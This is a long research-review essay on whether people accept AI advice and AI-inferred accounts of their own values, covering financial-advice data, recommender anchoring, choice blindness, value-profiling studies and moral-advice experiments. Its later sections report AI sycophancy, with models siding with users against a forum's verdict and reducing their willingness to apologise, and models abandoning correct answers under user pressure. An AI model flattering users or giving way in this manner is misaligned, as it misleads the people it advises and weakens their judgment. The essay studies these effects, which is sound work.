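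Rejecting advice was sometimes sensible. Soleimanof and Neufeld looked at how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. Among people whose confidence matched well, 48% of those with low confidence moved towards the advice, compared with 14% of those with high confidence, so they mostly took advice when they needed it. Confidence made less difference to whether people followed the advice when it was a poor guide to their accuracy.

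Ruth could therefore keep the same score and signature after the assistant's description but become less certain of both. She might take the job and spend the first month wondering whether the assistant had been right. Measuring her choice and the weight she gave the advice would not reveal this doubt, so experimenters also need to measure confidence.

### Financial advice outside the laboratory

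Surveys show the same combination of low trust and substantial use. A 2026 Gallup study found that 18% of Americans seeking financial guidance use AI tools, but that most people still trust human advisers more for major decisions (Revell, 2026, *Most Americans still trust financial advisors over AI tools*). An earlier survey for the Finra Investor Education Foundation found that only 5% used AI for financial guidance, compared with 63% who consulted professionals and 56% who asked friends and family (InvestmentNews, *AI vs. human advice*).

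The rise from 5% to 18% is only a rough sign of growth, since the surveys asked different people different questions. Wording makes a large difference. MIT Sloan (2026) reports that more than half of adults in the United States and the United Kingdom have asked generative AI for financial advice. Someone who once asked a chatbot to explain a mortgage counts toward that figure, but may not think of herself as using AI for guidance.

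Such surveys don't show that people rely on machines they distrust. The 18% who use AI might be the same people who trust it, in which case nobody's behavior contradicts what they report. Even a user with little trust may have a good reason to ask a chatbot, since it costs far less than a financial adviser, is available at midnight, and gives answers the user can check before acting on them.

Trading records show more directly what people do after they start asking an assistant questions. In *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, Baldinger (2026) studied an American wealth-management platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. The data linked investors' questions and the assistant's answers to the investors' later transactions. Baldinger used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in people's behaviour after they adopt the assistant with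 the change over the same period among people who haven't adopted it yet. Suppose the share of index funds grew by 10 percentage points among new users and by 4 among the others; the estimated effect would be 6 points.

Baldinger estimated that adopting the assistant raised investment in index funds, relative to individual stocks, by 7.6 percentage points. He also estimated that investors came 0.43 percentage points closer, on average, to the return they could have expected for the risk they were taking. The improvement was 1.01 percentage points for people whose portfolios had been the least diversified.

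These are large sums for anyone with a pension's worth of savings, and no experimenter was watching. But people chose whether to use the assistant, so the estimate covers only willing users. It can't show how much the same answers would have influenced investors who didn't use it, or whether a human adviser would have had more influence.

People may act on distrust mainly by avoiding AI. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) describes a British report in which 42% of people said they deliberately limit how much AI they use, largely because of concerns about privacy and security. This figure is again self-reported, and it may include people who still use AI every day, such as someone who has cut down from ten questions a day to five. Still, an experiment on advice could easily miss such people, because the experimenter shows them the advice whether or not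 they would have asked for it.

The financial studies make most sense if distrust affects whether people consult a machine more than what they do with its answer. Musso and Kappes found that trust predicted people's choice of adviser but not their response to the advice. In *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, participants who could choose their source of advice mostly avoided the one that other participants followed more. The dating advice adverts that Castelo and colleagues used also fit this explanation, since people decided whether to click before reading any advice.

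On this account, people do act on their aversion to machines, but they do so early, when deciding whether to hear a machine's opinion. The aversion offers little protection when a machine gives its opinion unasked. Ruth never asked her assistant what she values most, and she had read its answer before she could decline to hear it.

### Following advice about one's own life

The investment studies and the donation experiment all concern money, but people also take advice from chatbots about personal matters. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Luettgau and colleagues had people talk to an AI for 20 minutes, and the participants later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. So people don't seem to limit AI advice to numerical tasks, even though the view about personal tasks implies that they would resist it on these subjects.

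This evidence is limited because it relies on people's own reports that they followed advice. Someone may say she followed advice to exercise more when she took only one walk, or when she had already planned to join a gym. To show that the advice changed what people did, researchers need to compare them with people who received none, preferably using some record other than memory.

Whether people follow personal advice also depends on what it says. *Tailored to you* describes an experiment in which Landes and colleagues (2026) varied how well an AI justified its moral advice. Few people adopted the advice when the justification was bad. This supports Musso and Kappes' explanation, since people seem to respond to the advice itself and not just to their opinion of its source.

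A defender of the view about personal tasks could accept all of this and still deny that it shows much about values. People can try most advice with little risk. Ruth can follow a suggestion to ask her manager for another week, or to talk to someone who already does the job, without agreeing with the assistant about anything important. If the suggestion turns out badly, she has lost a week or an hour. She can't try out the assistant's claim that she values time with her children more than the promotion in the same way. If she accepts it, she may have to see ten years of career decisions differently.

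This reply applies most strongly to the investment experiments. A participant who lets an AI change her investment from £40 to £57 accepts that it may know more about investing than she does, which few people would find insulting, whereas the assistant's description of Ruth implies that it may know more about Ruth than she does. The meta-analyses also support the reply, because the preference for humans was weaker when decisions had little personal relevance. Li and colleagues also found lower acceptance of AI for tasks that involved moral judgment (by 0.20) or sensitive personal information (by 0.23), after adjusting for other differences.

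But the reply shows only that evidence from investments doesn't automatically apply to judgments about people themselves, not that people resist those judgments in practice. The medical surveys and the adverts for dating advice don't show this either, because nobody in them received a judgment and had to decide what to do with it. Following several small pieces of advice can also amount to something like acceptance. If Ruth asks for the extra week, then asks about shorter hours, then turns down the travel, all at the assistant's suggestion, she has arranged her life around its description of her without saying that she believes it.

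An experiment could settle much of this. The participants would need to have chatted with an assistant for several months. At the start, each would divide 100 points among the things that matter to them, such as career, family and friends, and say whether they would rather have a machine or a person describe their values. The researchers would then randomly assign them to one of four groups:

- One would read a description of their values that the assistant had inferred from their chats, labelled as the assistant's.
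- Another would read the same kind of description, also inferred by the assistant, but labelled as the work of a person who had read the chats.
- The next would read no description, which would show how much people's answers drift on their own.
- The last could choose between the two sources or decline to read any description at all.

Everyone would divide the points again and rate their confidence. A month later, they would decide whether to actually give something up, such as a free evening in exchange for well-paid extra work.

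If reported distrust has no effect on what people do with a judgment about themselves, the label should affect neither how far those who said they preferred a human move towards the description nor what they choose later. If it does, they should move less when the description is labelled as the assistant's. If people act on distrust mainly by avoiding the assistant, the two labelled groups should respond alike, while many people in the group free to choose should turn the assistant down. An 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 0.21 would require about 360 people in each labelled group, more than the first investment experiment had in total.

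## Whether people can tell when a machine is wrong about them

People lose confidence in a machine after it makes mistakes, but only if they notice them. Suppose Ruth values her work most, and writes about missed bedtimes because they are the one part of her week that goes badly. Her assistant mistakenly tells her that time with her children matters more to her than the promotion. She thinks about it for an evening and decides that it sounds right, and if anything, she now trusts the assistant a little more.

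A person's ability to catch a machine's mistake about her depends largely on what she can compare the claim with. If an assistant predicts that she will enjoy a film, she can watch it and know within two hours whether she did.

If the assistant says that Ruth turned down a similar job three years ago, she can search her memory. This is a weaker check, because misleading information about an event can change what people later recall of it, which psychologists call the misinformation effect. But there is usually some fact that could settle the matter. *Self-delivered misinformation* describes an experiment in which 54 people watched a four-minute film of a kidnapping and answered questions about it. The experimenters secretly altered some of the answers, discussed them with the participants and then tested their memory again. Anyone could check the participants' memories by replaying the film,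 and Ruth may still have the email in which she declined the job.

When the assistant tells her what she values most, she has nothing to replay and can only reflect with the claim already in mind. The claim may lead her to think of the school play she missed instead of the afternoon she won her first big client, and that memory will then seem to confirm it.

### Ratings that move towards the prediction

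Even after watching a film, people can be swayed by a predicted rating, so their own rating is not a fully independent check on the prediction. In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) asked people to rate films that they had rated before. When the screen showed no prediction, people mostly gave the same rating again. When the researchers displayed a "predicted" rating one point above or below the original, the new ratings tended to move in the same direction. These people were rating from memory, though, so they may have relied on the prediction because they had forgotten how much they liked the films.

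Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, asked for ratings immediately after viewing. In their first study, 206 people watched an episode of a situation comedy that none of them had seen, and rated it from 1 to 5 stars. The researchers told some of them that a recommender system expected them to give it 4.5 stars, and told others 1.5. Both numbers were invented. An earlier version of the work, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (2011), gives the average ratings:

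| When people saw the prediction | Prediction of 4.5 | Prediction of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 3.48 | 2.78 |
| After the episode | 3.43 | 2.88 |
| Before the episode, from a system "in its early stages" | 3.08 | 2.83 |

People who saw no prediction gave the episode 3.22.

The prediction had about as much effect when people saw it after watching the episode, so it seems to have influenced how they answered the question more than how they experienced the programme. The effect was smaller when the researchers described the system as still under development, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that the effect didn't come only from seeing a number. People apparently treated the prediction as evidence about their own enjoyment, and gave it less weight when the system sounded unreliable.

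In the second study, 197 people watched episodes chosen by a real recommender system. After adjusting for the system's original predictions, people who saw predictions raised by 1.5 stars rated the episodes about half a star higher than people who saw them lowered by 1.5 stars. Seeing an unaltered prediction had no detectable effect compared with seeing none.

In the third study, 61 people each rated 50 jokes, and a recommender system used these ratings to predict how they would rate 40 others. The researchers moved 30 of the 40 predictions up or down by 0.5, 1 or 1.5 stars before showing them to people. On average, people's ratings moved by 0.35 stars for every star the researchers added or took away. People usually move about that far towards another person's advice, although here they were only reporting how funny they had found a joke. The effect varied widely between people, and some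 showed no sign of following the predictions.

An effect of this size can hide part of a machine's error. Suppose a man would have given a joke 3 stars, but the system displays a prediction of 4.5. At the average rate, he gives it about 3.5. The system was wrong by 1.5 stars, but the recorded error is only about 1. A company that checks its predictions against its customers' later ratings will therefore overestimate its system's accuracy. The man can still see that the prediction was too high, but he will underestimate by how much.

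People might also adjust their ratings out of politeness or uncertainty about what 3 stars means. But the effect isn't confined to star ratings. In *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers’ Willingness to Pay*, randomly assigned song recommendations affected how much participants were willing to pay for the songs, even after the researchers accounted for participants' preferences.

### How accurate predictions can misstate what someone wants

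A machine can also be wrong about someone even when all of its predictions come true. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an imaginary "smart pantry" that orders food based on what its owner eats. It always reorders milk, and it finds new foods that the owner likes. But the owner can't resist Doritos, so they used to keep only a few small bags in the house. The pantry gradually replaces these with large bags, then orders more of those, and the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to.

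The pantry observes only which food disappears. The owner eats some food because they want it on reflection, and some because it is in front of them. The pantry learns to predict, correctly, that if it orders a large bag, the owner will eat a large bag. Its designers make a mistake when they treat this prediction as a preference. Kleinberg and colleagues use "preference" to mean what people would choose if they deliberated more, and the owner would then choose the small bags.

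More data of the same kind wouldn't solve this. Suppose two people each eat the Doritos on nine evenings out of ten. One is glad every time, while the other is glad twice and annoyed with himself seven times. A system that predicts "will eat" is right 90% of the time for both. Another hundred evenings of data would give a more precise estimate of how often they eat the Doritos, but it still wouldn't distinguish the two people.

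Kleinberg and colleagues call this an inversion problem because the system has to work backwards from behaviour to the mental state that produced it. They compare it to sonar. A submarine's crew hears only echoes, but can turn an echo's delay into a distance because physics explains how fast sound travels through water. A pantry would need a comparable theory of how wanting and temptation lead to eating.

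An inversion problem also makes it harder for people to notice that a machine is wrong about them. Participants in the 2015 admissions experiment judged the model by its record. Someone who judged the pantry the same way would compare its predictions with the empty bags and find hardly any mistakes. The owner in the example eventually becomes suspicious because their clothes no longer fit, but there may be no such sign when a machine misjudges someone's values.

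The pantry example is fictional, but Kleinberg and colleagues also describe a 2022 audit of Facebook, whose feed ranks friends' posts by how likely the user is to engage with them. In the United States, the feed ranked posts by Black friends lower for White users, and posts by White friends lower for Black users. In India, it ranked posts by Muslim friends lower for Hindu users. These differences remained after the auditors adjusted for how interested users were in the content. When the auditors asked users which posts they wanted to see, the users' answers didn't favour their own group.

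Two findings suggest that the feed had learned from quick reactions that users wouldn't endorse on reflection. The feature that suggests new friends, which people use more deliberately, didn't show the same pattern, and the bias seemed to grow under time pressure in a laboratory version. Some users, though, may have hidden a preference they were ashamed of.

Kleinberg and colleagues recommend encouraging a small number of people to think about what they want, and using their answers to learn which behaviour is misleading. A survey might show that 50-year-olds deeply regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week while teenage athletes don't much mind, and the pantry could then treat the two groups differently. The pantry could also compare quick behaviour with slower behaviour, as a website can compare what people click on with what they read to the end.

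This remedy relies on people's own answers to correct the machine, so it works best if the machine hasn't already influenced those answers. If a pantry greeted its owner every morning as a Doritos fan and then asked how much they liked Doritos, the answer would partly reflect the greeting.

### Defending choices and opinions that were never one's own

People sometimes accept a false account of what they have just said. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and others showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but in three of the 15 rounds used a card trick to hand over the other one. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, people failed to notice 87% of the swaps at the time, and 70% were still undetected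 by the end of the experiment. Some people justified their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

People might pay more attention to their morals than to something as trivial as a face. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a scale from 1 to 9. Half rated general principles, such as whether society should put citizens' welfare above their personal integrity. The others rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as government surveillance of email.

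When participants turned the page, a slip of paper with some of the original statements stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed a new set underneath. Two of the statements that participants then read aloud said the opposite of the originals, but the ratings beside them hadn't changed. Someone who had strongly agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor email now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter asked participants to explain their opinions.

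Participants corrected 47% of the reversed answers, either immediately or when the experimenters questioned them afterwards. Most participants (69%) missed at least one of their two reversals. Independent raters, who didn't know the original answers, judged that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original opinion at least once.

Indifference doesn't fully explain why people missed reversals of their answers. The reversals they missed had moved their opinion by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. People noticed reversals more often when they had agreed or disagreed strongly, but they still missed 31% when their original answer was at either end of the scale. People who said they generally held strong moral opinions did no better than others.

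Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the face experiment with answers from language models. Fifty people working online chose the better of two answers to a question and then explained why. Four times, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as their choice. They failed to report 91% of these swaps, even though the original trick, according to *Magic on the Menu*, worked better with an experimenter present than on a computer screen. One participant chose an answer that traced Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus, then praised the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

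These people had little reason to care which answer they had chosen, and they couldn't look at both answers again. The experiment therefore shows more about how carefully people check routine work than about how well they know themselves.

These experiments gave people a false record of their own answers, which is harder to doubt than somebody else's opinion. None of them had a machine tell people what they valued. Ruth knows that the description comes from the assistant, and she can disagree with it. Her position would be more like that of the people in the park if the assistant told her, "You said in March that your family comes first," when she hadn't. An honest mistake of this kind is quite possible, since some of the notes in ChatGPT's memory have little support in what the user wrote.

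### Descriptions that would fit almost anyone

People also too readily accept vague descriptions of themselves. The psychologist Bertram Forer reported in 1949 that he had given his students a personality test and then handed them all the same text, which they took to be their individual results. It said, for example, that they had a great need for other people to like them. On average, the students rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5. This tendency is now known as the Forer effect, or the Barnum effect.

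A vague description can be true. Most students probably did want other people to like them. Their mistake was to take a text that fitted everyone as evidence that the test had discovered something particular to them. Ruth might react the same way if the assistant told her that she is ambitious but sometimes wonders if she is missing what really matters. She could recognise the problem by asking whether her colleagues would also accept that description of themselves.

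Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, tested whether people would accept invented predictions about themselves that were attributed to an AI. Their 238 participants gave their birth details, took a short personality test and played an investment game with $10,000 in virtual money. Each person then read three predictions about their future investing, supposedly from astrology, personality psychology and an AI that had analysed their behaviour. The researchers had written the predictions in advance, without using the participants' information. A random half of the participants read that they were rational investors who would do better than average, while the rest read that they were impulsive and would do worse.

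The statistical model estimated that women with a bachelor's degree, its reference group, would rate the validity of the flattering AI prediction at 5.10 on a scale from 1 to 7. The astrological prediction scored 0.66 points lower, and the one from personality psychology scored about the same as the AI's. Unflattering predictions scored 1.19 points lower than flattering ones, which puts the unflattering AI prediction at about 3.9, just below the middle of the scale.

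People generally believed a machine that had no information about them if it said something nice about them, and were undecided if it didn't. This could cause trouble for Ruth, because most parents would like to hear that they value time with their children more than a promotion. If the assistant had told her that she cared more about the promotion, she would probably have looked much harder for evidence against it, even though it would have been right.

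Lee and colleagues also found that people who believed the astrological prediction more tended to believe the AI's more, which they call "rational superstition". But their sample predictions describe the investor in almost the same way, whichever source they supposedly come from. A woman who considers herself a careful investor could agree with all three just because they match her view of herself. The experiment also included no genuine AI predictions, so it can't show whether people would have found accurate predictions more convincing than invented ones.

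When a language model explains a wrong claim, the claim can seem better supported. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) compared answers simulated by language models, including GPT 5.2, with the results of 29 real tests in which organisations had asked people which design they preferred. The models failed to predict what people preferred, but their explanations often sounded plausible enough to hide this. The researchers could see the errors because they had the real results, whereas a designer without those results would have had only the explanations to judge by.

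### Learning about oneself or following a suggestion

People have a fair chance of noticing when a machine makes a gross mistake about something that matters to them. People in the park corrected almost half of the reversals, and more when they felt strongly. The politically active among them caught reversals of current issues more often than reversals of general principles. Cosley and colleagues found that users could detect systems that manipulated predictions. Participants in the study by Yun and colleagues spotted a persona that was their opposite.

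Some people may also notice a mistake without mentioning it. In Wu's experiment, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and some people who hadn't reported a problem gave explanations that matched their original answer. Hall and colleagues tried to make corrections easy by telling participants that there was no hurry and that nobody would judge their opinions, but participants may still have found it hard to contradict a stranger.

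The effects may also be small or short-lived. A third of a star is a minor change for most people. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that people came to like a rejected option more after a swap, but this was within seconds of the choice, which is little evidence that the change would last a month. However, in other research that Wu cites, people's later choices between faces followed the swapped ones, and reversing people's political answers shifted how they intended to vote.

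But a person who changes their answer may have learned something. Ruth can't remember everything she wrote in a year, and the assistant can search all of it. If it points out that she has cancelled dinner with friends eleven times but never missed one of her daughter's swimming lessons, she has good reason to reconsider what matters to her.

Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, found that people respond to recommendations partly as information. For six months they followed more than 1,000 users of the film-rating site MovieLens, and randomly divided the 750 films with the highest predictions for each user into three groups. The site could recommend films from the first group. The researchers asked users about films from the second without recommending them, and did neither with the third. Users watched 1.2% of the films in the third group. Being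 asked about a film raised this by 0.2 percentage points, while a recommendation raised it by 1.8 points.

Recommendations moved users' expectations closer to the site's prediction mainly when the users had been uncertain about a film. They also made users more likely to open the film's details page. Both responses are sensible for someone who knows little about a film. But these users hadn't seen the films yet, and the site had ratings from people who had. An assistant has no such obvious advantage over Ruth in judging her values.

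The experiment with invented ratings is harder to interpret as learning. Participants could reasonably think that a recommender system's ratings might reflect their taste. But the numbers 1.5 and 4.5 contained no information about any of them, so they couldn't have learned anything true about themselves from the number they saw.

The same idea could separate learning from suggestion when the subject is values. Researchers could give some people a description inferred from their own chats and others a description inferred from a stranger's, while telling everyone that the description was based on their own. Suppose people divide 100 points among the things they value, both before and after reading the description. If those given their own description move an average of 12 points towards it, and those given a stranger's move 9, most of the movement doesn't depend on whether the description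 was about them. If the figures were 12 and 1, learning would be a much better explanation.

The researchers would eventually have to tell the second group the truth, and could then ask them to divide the points again. People who changed their answers only because they trusted the description should go back to their original ones. If they didn't, the false description would still be affecting them after they had lost their reason to believe it. Some might have a good reason to keep their new answers, since even a wrong description can make someone think of something true.

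What people do after accepting a machine's description of them can be a misleading test of whether it was right, because accepting it may change what they value. If Ruth accepts the assistant's description and shortens her hours, she will spend more evenings with her children and may come to value them more, so the claim could become true because she believed it. Evidence from before she read the description doesn't have this problem. If she had kept a diary for two years, out of the assistant's sight, and noted each night how worthwhile the day had felt, she could check whether her new answer fitted those notes better than her old one. The notes would also be more useful than a record of how she had spent her time, which would bring back the inversion problem.

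Asking the assistant whether it is sure probably wouldn't help much. Wu also tested 15 language models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on pairs of answers. Among the 13 models with a clean comparison, the median model gave in 91% of the time when a user pressed it to abandon its choice. Newer models may give in less often. But if Ruth's assistant behaved like these, it would withdraw a correct description of her about as readily as a wrong one, so she couldn't use the withdrawal to judge whether the description was right.

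A simpler precaution is for her to write down what she values before she reads the description. She could then see that time with her children had gone from 40 points to 50 overnight, and ask herself what she had learned in between.

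## What makes people accept a machine's account of their values

If Ruth now gives time with her children 50 points instead of 40, she may not be able to say what persuaded her. The assistant may have been right. It may have given reasons that matter to her, such as how few years her children will still live at home. It may have told her something she already half believed. Or she may have come to trust it so much over a year of chats that she would have believed almost anything it said about her.

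Accuracy, shared reasons, agreement and familiarity usually occur together. An accurate description tends to agree with what a person already thinks and to cite reasons they recognise, and an assistant is both more familiar and better informed after a year of chats than in its first week. Finding out which of these matters requires changing one while keeping the others fixed. The experiments from 2025 and 2026 that come closest to doing this are about advice, though a smaller study had people judge a machine's account of their own values.

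### Twenty people look at their own profiles

In that study, by Yun and colleagues, 20 participants chatted with a bot called Day for about a month, sending 159 messages each on average. Day's instructions were to talk like a good friend and didn't mention values. Each participant then spent about 90 minutes in a video interview, looking at how software had interpreted the chats.

The participants first looked at the map of their topics, and 18 of the 20 agreed that it was accurate. Some pointed out omissions. One woman said that if she only ever talked about her job, the machine's picture of her would contain only her job. Yun and colleagues did not have a comparison group look at a stranger's map, and a map of one's own conversations is bound to look familiar.

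The imitations are better evidence, because participants rated them without knowing how the researchers had made them. A language model answered five questions as if it were the participant. One was about wealth, one was about community and individual freedom, and the participant had written the other three (for example, "what does love mean to you?"). Each question had four answers. The model based one on the participant's chats, one on their values questionnaire and one on random values, and wrote the last as the participant's opposite. Participants rated each answer from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me):

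| Basis of the imitation | Wealth | Community or freedom | Participant's own questions | Overall, as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 | 77% |
| Questionnaire | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 | 73% |
| Random values | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 | 51% |
| Opposite of the participant | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 | 35% |

(The percentage is the average rating minus 1, divided by 5, so a rating of 1 counts as 0% and a rating of 6 as 100%.)

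People clearly preferred imitations that drew on real information about them. With 20 people, the four-point lead of the chats over the questionnaire means little. The random imitation did fairly well considering it had nothing to do with the participant, and some people said they gave it middling scores because it was pleasant or general enough to fit anyone. The ratings also mix opinions with style, so an answer could seem "like me" because it began with the participant's usual filler word, even if its opinion was wrong.

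Participants then compared two charts of their 19 values, again without labels. One came from their own questionnaire answers, and the other from answers the model had predicted from their chats. Fifteen people (75%) thought their own chart represented them better, and five chose the machine's. If people had picked at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

The five gave various explanations. One had misread some of the survey questions, and another said that Koreans like her tend to choose middle answers. So the machine's chart may have been more accurate for some of them, though nobody can check.

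The model's predictions matched people's own answers exactly 30% of the time and came within one point on the six-point scale 64% of the time. Coming within one point is easy on such a short scale, since a program that always answered 4 would do so whenever the participant had answered 3, 4 or 5.

Once they had chosen, participants could read the model's explanation for each prediction. One man had rated the security and stability of his country 5 out of 6. The model had predicted 2, with the explanation that he didn't really think about it, but the subject had never come up in the chats. After reading this, he decided the model was right. Yun and colleagues regard his reaction as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment. Another man laughed at the explanation he received, which cited his cheap kebab lunch as evidence that he didn't care about being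 wealthy.

By the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values, and 17 were worried about companies using it to build profiles of people's values. The participants were all in their twenties, and the researchers recruited them through personal and professional networks, so some may have answered favorably out of politeness to a friend.

Yun and colleagues state that they measured perceived accuracy. The only standard was each participant's opinion of themselves, so the results can't separate accuracy from agreement. If the model had correctly told a vain man that he was vain, he would probably have rated the answer "not like me", and it would have been counted as a failure.

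### Advisers that argue from a person's own values

People might accept a machine's conclusion because they share the reasons behind it. To test this, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, separated what an adviser recommends from why. They illustrate the idea with a dilemma very like Ruth's, in which somebody who cares most about family has to choose between a promotion and more time with the children:

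| What the adviser shares with the person | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Option and reasons | Keep the family time | Being there for your children is how you care for them |
| Option only | Keep the family time | Saying no now leaves you free for a bigger offer later |
| Reasons only | Take the promotion | The extra money will help you care for them in the long run |

The 121 participants, from the United States and the United Kingdom, filled in a 21-item values questionnaire and then read eight dilemmas, each between two values. For example, going to a close friend's birthday represented caring about people close to you, and staying home to prepare a presentation represented achievement. The researchers treated the option that matched a participant's higher-scoring value as the one that person favoured.

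A language model wrote four replies to each dilemma in advance, one for each combination of option and value. Each participant saw three of these, from chatbots named after colours. Each chatbot was consistent across all eight dilemmas, so if the blue one shared a participant's reasons but not their choice in one dilemma, it did so in all of them. After each dilemma, participants chose which chatbot they would want to ask about a similar decision.

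In 40% of cases, participants chose the adviser that shared only their reasons. They chose the one that shared both their reasons and their option in 31% of cases, and the one that shared only their option in 29%. The first adviser's lead was too large to be due to chance. Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an alternative to their own inclination if it is based on what they care about.

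The percentages also fit a simpler explanation, that people ignored the reasons and picked any adviser that recommended what they would do anyway. In every dilemma, two of the three advisers recommended the supposedly favoured option, and people picked one of those two in 60% of choices. If the questionnaire correctly predicts what people would do 60% of the time, those two advisers would get about 30% of the choices each, and the third, which recommended the other option, would get the remaining 40%. Park and colleagues found almost exactly these figures. On this explanation, people were looking for agreement, and they picked the adviser that seemed to disagree with them most often because no other adviser made the same recommendation.

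A questionnaire could easily be wrong that often. A man who cares more about his friends than his career may still skip the party because he saw his friend on Tuesday and the presentation is tomorrow. Park and colleagues acknowledge that people's measured values don't necessarily match the decisions they would make. The experiment would have been much more informative if participants had said what they would do before seeing any advice.

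Two advisers recommended the same option and differed only in their reasons, so comparing them is the cleanest test of the effect of shared reasons. Participants chose them almost equally often (31% and 29%), and chance could easily explain the difference. A fourth reply, recommending the other option for the other value's reasons, would have provided another such test, but the experiment didn't include one. It therefore can't show that shared reasons made the opposite recommendation more attractive.

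Participants then imagined using the same advisers for new tasks, such as answering an apology or screening job applicants. This time they saw no replies to the task but could look back at each adviser's earlier answers. The preference for the adviser that shared only their reasons disappeared, and no adviser was reliably ahead. The reasons-only adviser lost 12.9 percentage points relative to the one that shared both.

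Park and colleagues think people may pay more attention to an adviser's decisions when the adviser will do more for them. The simpler explanation also predicts this shift. With no recommendation on the screen to agree with, people had to judge each adviser by its record, and the other two had probably more often recommended the option people wanted.

### Good reasons, absurd reasons and none

If people weigh a machine's reasons, advice with good reasons should persuade them more than a bare recommendation. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested this with everyday moral dilemmas in which people choose between their own interest and somebody else's. They distinguish believing something because an adviser says it, which they call deferring, from changing one's mind because the adviser's reasons are good. A woman is deferring if she doesn't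 buy an expensive mountain bike because her brother told her not to. If she decides against it because he reminds her that her route to work is flat and paved, she is weighing a reason, which would be just as good if it came from a stranger.

In Landes and colleagues' third study, a language model gave good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons for its recommendation. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none. They write that absurd reasons "may actively undermine" persuasion, which is more cautious than the summary in *Tailored to you*.

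Their other studies varied the adviser. In one, participants read the same kind of advice, believing it came from either a language model or a human philosopher. They trusted the philosopher more but were equally persuaded by both. In another, participants used a real language model that the researchers had set up to give either sensible advice or inappropriate, rambling advice. The model then appeared to give reasonable advice on a new dilemma, and this advice was equally persuasive whether the earlier advice had been sensible or not.

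That last result seems to conflict with evidence that people turn away from a machine after seeing it make mistakes. But moral dilemmas come without a correct answer to check the advice against, and the new advice looked fine when people read it. Landes and colleagues conclude that people decide whether to defer one response at a time, based roughly on whether the advice seems good enough.

This would explain the two men's reactions in the study by Yun and colleagues. One man saw that the reason about his kebab was bad and dismissed it. The other accepted the reason about national security because it looked respectable, although it rested on nothing he had said. Reasons may therefore matter more because bad ones put people off than because good ones persuade them.

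The good reasons in these dilemmas were not chosen to suit each participant's values, so the experiment tested the quality of reasons and not whether people shared them. Other research by Everett suggests that the kind of reasoning does affect trust. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* reports that trust in AI depends partly on whether people feel comfortable with its moral reasoning. Myers and Everett found in 2025 that people expected AI advisers to be more utilitarian (judging actions by their total consequences) and distrusted advisers that were. But greater trust doesn't always make advice more persuasive, since the people who trusted the philosopher more than the language model didn't follow the philosopher's advice more.

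### Chatbots that take the user's side

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 1,604 people in total, on how sycophancy affects people who ask for advice about a quarrel. The final version, published in *Science* under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 people.

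In one study, 11 models, including GPT-4o, approved of what users had done 49% more often than people did. The models also judged posts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum had ruled against the writer, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time. Newer models may flatter users less.

In two of the experiments, people imagined being the writer of one of these posts. They read a reply that either approved of what they had done or sided with the forum. In the other experiment, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had set the chatbot either to approve or to disapprove, and the approving one did so about as often as leading commercial models. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they felt in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by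 apologising. The table gives the average rating after approval minus the average after disapproval:

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral wording | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, AI or human label | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people talked about their own lives, perhaps because they knew more about the conflict than they had told the chatbot. They were still substantial for one short conversation. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% apologised or admitted fault after disapproval from the chatbot, compared with 50% after approval.

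People also had a higher opinion of the chatbot that approved of them. In the live chats, they rated the quality of its answers 0.46 points higher and trusted its competence and integrity more, by similar amounts. They were more likely to say they would use it again. Some called it "objective" or "fair", although it had taken their side.

This is strong evidence that agreement makes people accept a machine's judgment, because the researchers chose at random who received agreement. In the imagined conflicts, people preferred the reply that agreed with them even though it was probably wrong, at least if the forum's verdict was right.

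Telling people that the reply came from a human raised their trust in it and their opinion of its quality, but didn't detectably affect how much it changed their judgment of themselves. This fits other evidence that distrust of machines affects what people say about advice more than how they use it.

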